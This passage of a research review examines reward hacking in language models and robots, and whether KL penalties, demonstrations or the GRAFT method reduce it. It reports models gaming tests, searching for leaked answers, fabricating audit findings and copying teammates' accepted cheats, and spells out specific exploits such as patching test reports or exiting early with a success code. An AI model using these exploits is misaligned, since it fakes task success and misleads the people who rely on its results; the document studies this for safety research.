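These experiments isolate the effect of a KL penalty more clearly than most robot studies. But they measure playing strength under a reward that was almost exactly what the designers wanted, since the agent's task was to win. They show that the penalty can help an agent find good strategies, but not whether it would stop the agent from exploiting a bad reward.

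AlphaStar's interface gave it some abilities that people don't have, such as selecting any group of units directly and aiming more precisely than a person at places outside the camera's view. Training an agent only to win would encourage it to use these advantages. Vinyals and colleagues report that in practice AlphaStar did not seem to use them, and they credit the human data. Their evidence is a statement by a professional player, and they don't report a comparison with an agent trained without human games. The example still suggests how anchoring an agent to demonstrations could discourage behaviour that designers forgot to prohibit, as long as that behaviour is rare in the demonstrations.

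### Exploitation by trained language models

The agent in the boat race had no general knowledge of racing, so it could not have known that its designers wanted it to finish. METR points out that this explanation does not apply to recent language models. After o3 produced a plan to exploit one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

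Instructions did not help much either. METR added different instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. METR knew of only one case of this behavior among people who had tried its tasks with money at stake for high scores, though they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

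o3 earned no reward for its scores on these tests. METR takes its behaviour as evidence of what had earned reward in training. But METR tested finished models and varied neither the demonstrations nor any penalty used to train them, so its results can't show what an anchor contributed. They do show that whatever examples of good conduct o3 had learned from, exploitation remained.

More recent models behave similarly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models problems they had not seen before, in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then the files where the version-control software stores that history, and finally the rest of the computer. They did this mainly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments where such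 searches succeed. That is plausible, but like METR, Gui examined trained models and did not isolate the effect of any part of their training.

Graders other than sets of tests can also be exploited. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, and the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same target was more robust. They also had to include targets with nothing to hide, because otherwise the model raised too many false alarms. The improvement came from changing the reward and the practice tasks, and the comparison of rewards provides no evidence about the effect of an anchor.

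Developers rely on similar repairs when training their own models. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage this behaviour.

### What is known about the KL penalty

The KL penalty is common in language-model training, but researchers can only tell how much exploitation it prevents by varying its strength and keeping everything else the same. The teacher-and-student experiment by Cohen and colleagues varied the KL limit and found that a tighter one reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, though this was only one experiment with a simple reward.

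Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, note that KL penalties limit what training can achieve and often make the model less capable. They use the starting model differently, as a baseline for inferring what a trained model was rewarded for. If training made some kind of response much more likely, that kind of response probably earned a high reward. They train a network to reconstruct the reward from these changes in likelihood, then look for text features that raise the reward mainly in known exploits, such as unnecessary length.

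One of Beigi and colleagues' repairs retrains the model on the reconstructed reward without those features, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. The penalty preserves the model's useful abilities, but because the original already exploits its reward, a strong penalty could also preserve some of the exploits. Beigi and colleagues report that their repairs reduced exploitation and kept the model's capabilities within 3 per cent of the original, but their comparisons of repairs don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

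In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied what happens after a model learns to exploit rewards in production training environments. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that learning to exploit rewards can also lead a model to deceive people and sabotage research. Such a finding makes preventing exploitation more important, but it doesn't show whether an anchor prevents it.

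*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* builds on the Anthropic study with openly available code. Its environments allow the same three exploits: a model can return an object that tests as equal to anything, end the program with a success code before the tests run, or add a file that changes the test report to "passed". The researchers record the exploitation rate and the KL divergence during training. These measurements can show how far a model has moved when exploitation begins, but runs with different penalties are needed to establish that a penalty would have prevented it.

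Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring how much different training pressures make a trait more or less common. In a training run with an anchor, the framework might show whether the reward was increasing the frequency of exploits faster than the anchor was reducing it.

### Worked examples that contain exploits

Anchoring a policy to demonstrations can make reward exploitation worse if the demonstrations include exploits. People who steer robots rarely try to fool the success test, but language-model developers often take demonstrations from other models, which may have passed their tests by exploiting them.

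*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests a model on a number game in which it must combine a list of whole numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. The model returns two pieces of code, one containing the solution and one that checks it. The training reward depends on whether the solution passes the returned check, so the model can earn the reward by replacing the check with one that always passes. The researchers measure true success with a separate check that they never use for training.

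The researchers first applied reinforcement learning to models that had not been fine-tuned on examples of the game, and some of these models resisted the exploit. The researchers then fine-tuned models on another model's examples, some of which contained exploits, before continuing with reinforcement learning. They conclude that such examples introduce a tendency to exploit, even in models that had initially resisted. Unlike most robot experiments, the study also separated the effect of the demonstrations' content from that of their quantity, by varying the share of examples with exploits while keeping the total number fixed.

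Ward and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning stage with a different model, Qwen3-8B. Afterwards, the model exploited the reward in only 4.7 per cent of attempts and used the check that always passes in 2.0 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it used that check in a majority of attempts. Someone who tested the model only before reinforcement learning might have thought the problem was minor.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty helps explain why a small amount of contamination matters. If an exploit and an honest solution earn the same reward, the penalised policy produces them in the same ratio as the starting model, however strong the penalty. Suppose the starting model exploits the tests in 2 per cent of its responses. Exploits then make up about 3 per cent of passing responses on a problem it solves honestly 60 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent on a problem it solves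 honestly 0.5 per cent of the time. If clean examples had kept the exploit rate down to 0.01 per cent, exploits would make up only 2 per cent of passing responses on the harder problem.

The result fits Gui's observation that models look for leaked answers mainly on the hardest problems. In real training, exploits can also spread to problems the model could have solved, because rewarding an exploit on one problem makes the model more likely to use it on others.

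### Separating the exploit from the skill

Developers can remove contaminated examples, but they may not be able to recognise them all. GRAFT, a method developed by Ward and colleagues, uses the exploits that developers can recognise. They freeze the original model and add two groups of new parameters. Each attempt updates both groups during training, unless a program flags it as an exploit, in which case it updates only the second. After training, the developers delete the second group, which ideally removes the learned exploit too.

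The frozen model with learned additions resembles a residual policy, but GRAFT does not limit how much the additions can change the output. GRAFT's protection comes from being able to remove part of what the model has learned.

On the number game, the program recognised only checks that always pass. The model used such checks in up to 38 per cent of attempts while both groups of parameters were active. After Ward and colleagues deleted the second group, exploitation of every kind fell almost to zero. In a version of the game with no opportunity to cheat, the model's success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. When they updated both groups on every attempt and then deleted the second, the model still cheated in about 22 per cent of attempts, so the fall to almost zero depended on updating the groups separately.

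Every version in this experiment started from the same contaminated fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates GRAFT's effect from that of the starting policy. GRAFT also trains the model on other problems where cheating is impossible. Ward and colleagues call this the anchor environment, but unlike an anchor in robot control, it doesn't tie the model to demonstrated behaviour.

A second experiment used demonstrations without reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on recordings of advanced language models doing command-line tasks. Half of the recordings contained exploits. The researchers labelled a fifth of those and left the rest among the honest recordings, so exploits made up about 44 per cent of the unlabelled data. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with weaknesses in their grading.

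With ordinary prompts, cheating exceeded about 5 per cent of tasks only after training on all the demonstrations or on all but the labelled exploits. Removing every exploit worked much better, but it also halved the number of training examples, so the demonstrations differed in quantity as well as content.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to look for ways around the intended solution. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while the original model and the one trained only on honest recordings each cheated on about 30 per cent of tasks. The honest recordings had taught the model how to do the tasks but hadn't made it less likely to cheat when told to. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the instruction isn't necessarily desirable, but the result suggests that GRAFT had removed the tendency to cheat.

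This second experiment had only one training run per method. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their tests used small models and simple monitors. GRAFT can fail if what the second group of parameters learns from recognised exploits doesn't carry over to unrecognised ones. It can also remove some useful skill, because training on unflagged attempts may store part of that skill in the parameters that developers later delete.

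### Copying a colleague's accepted shortcut

A language model can also follow an example that appears in its input, without being trained on it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions told agents not to write special code for particular tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

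In some experiments, the agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating program that had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only programs that did not cheat.

That comparison could overstate the influence of the example, since a team that has already produced a cheat may be working on a problem that makes every agent more likely to cheat. Vaid also planted cheats in the record, which avoids this bias. The table shows how many agents cheated for each number of accepted cheats in the record.

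| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

An accepted cheat might influence an agent by showing it how to pass the test, or by suggesting that the team allows cheating. Vaid separated these effects by changing the labels on identical code. With GPT-5.6 Luna, about 6 per cent of agents cheated when the record was empty and nothing explained how the team accepted work. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 64 per cent did, and when the cheat was labelled as accepted, about 96 per cent did. These figures come from separate experiments, but seeing code that worked seems to have had the larger effect, with approval adding to it.

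Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, another language model reviewed the programs and approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Honest examples could also lead to cheating. In a separate experiment, no agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14 per cent did after seeing six honest agents fail the faulty test. Demonstrations of the right behaviour are less persuasive when the record also shows that the behaviour didn't earn the reward.

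These experiments didn't change the models' weights, so they don't test an anchor in training. They isolate the effect of an example in the input, and that effect was mostly temporary. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

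The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026), a blog post replying to Vaid, the coding agent Claude Code worked 200 times on a project that contained an approved cheat. It never copied the cheat, but never removed it either.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that a range of models copied exploits. The researchers gave coding agents a colleague's programs from other tasks as references, all of which had passed a faulty check. Agents copied exploits more often when the exploits looked like ordinary testing files than when they were bare commands to stop the program. As Vaid notes, the study found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied exploits far more often than GPT-5.5, so it would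 be unwise to assume that one developer's models are immune.

Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a training set. The experiments with contaminated fine-tuning suggest that it could. Robot systems that store their own successful attempts as demonstrations face a similar risk. Vaid recommends accepting a program only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. Before storing a robot's attempt as a demonstration, engineers could likewise check its success with a sensor that the reward doesn't use.
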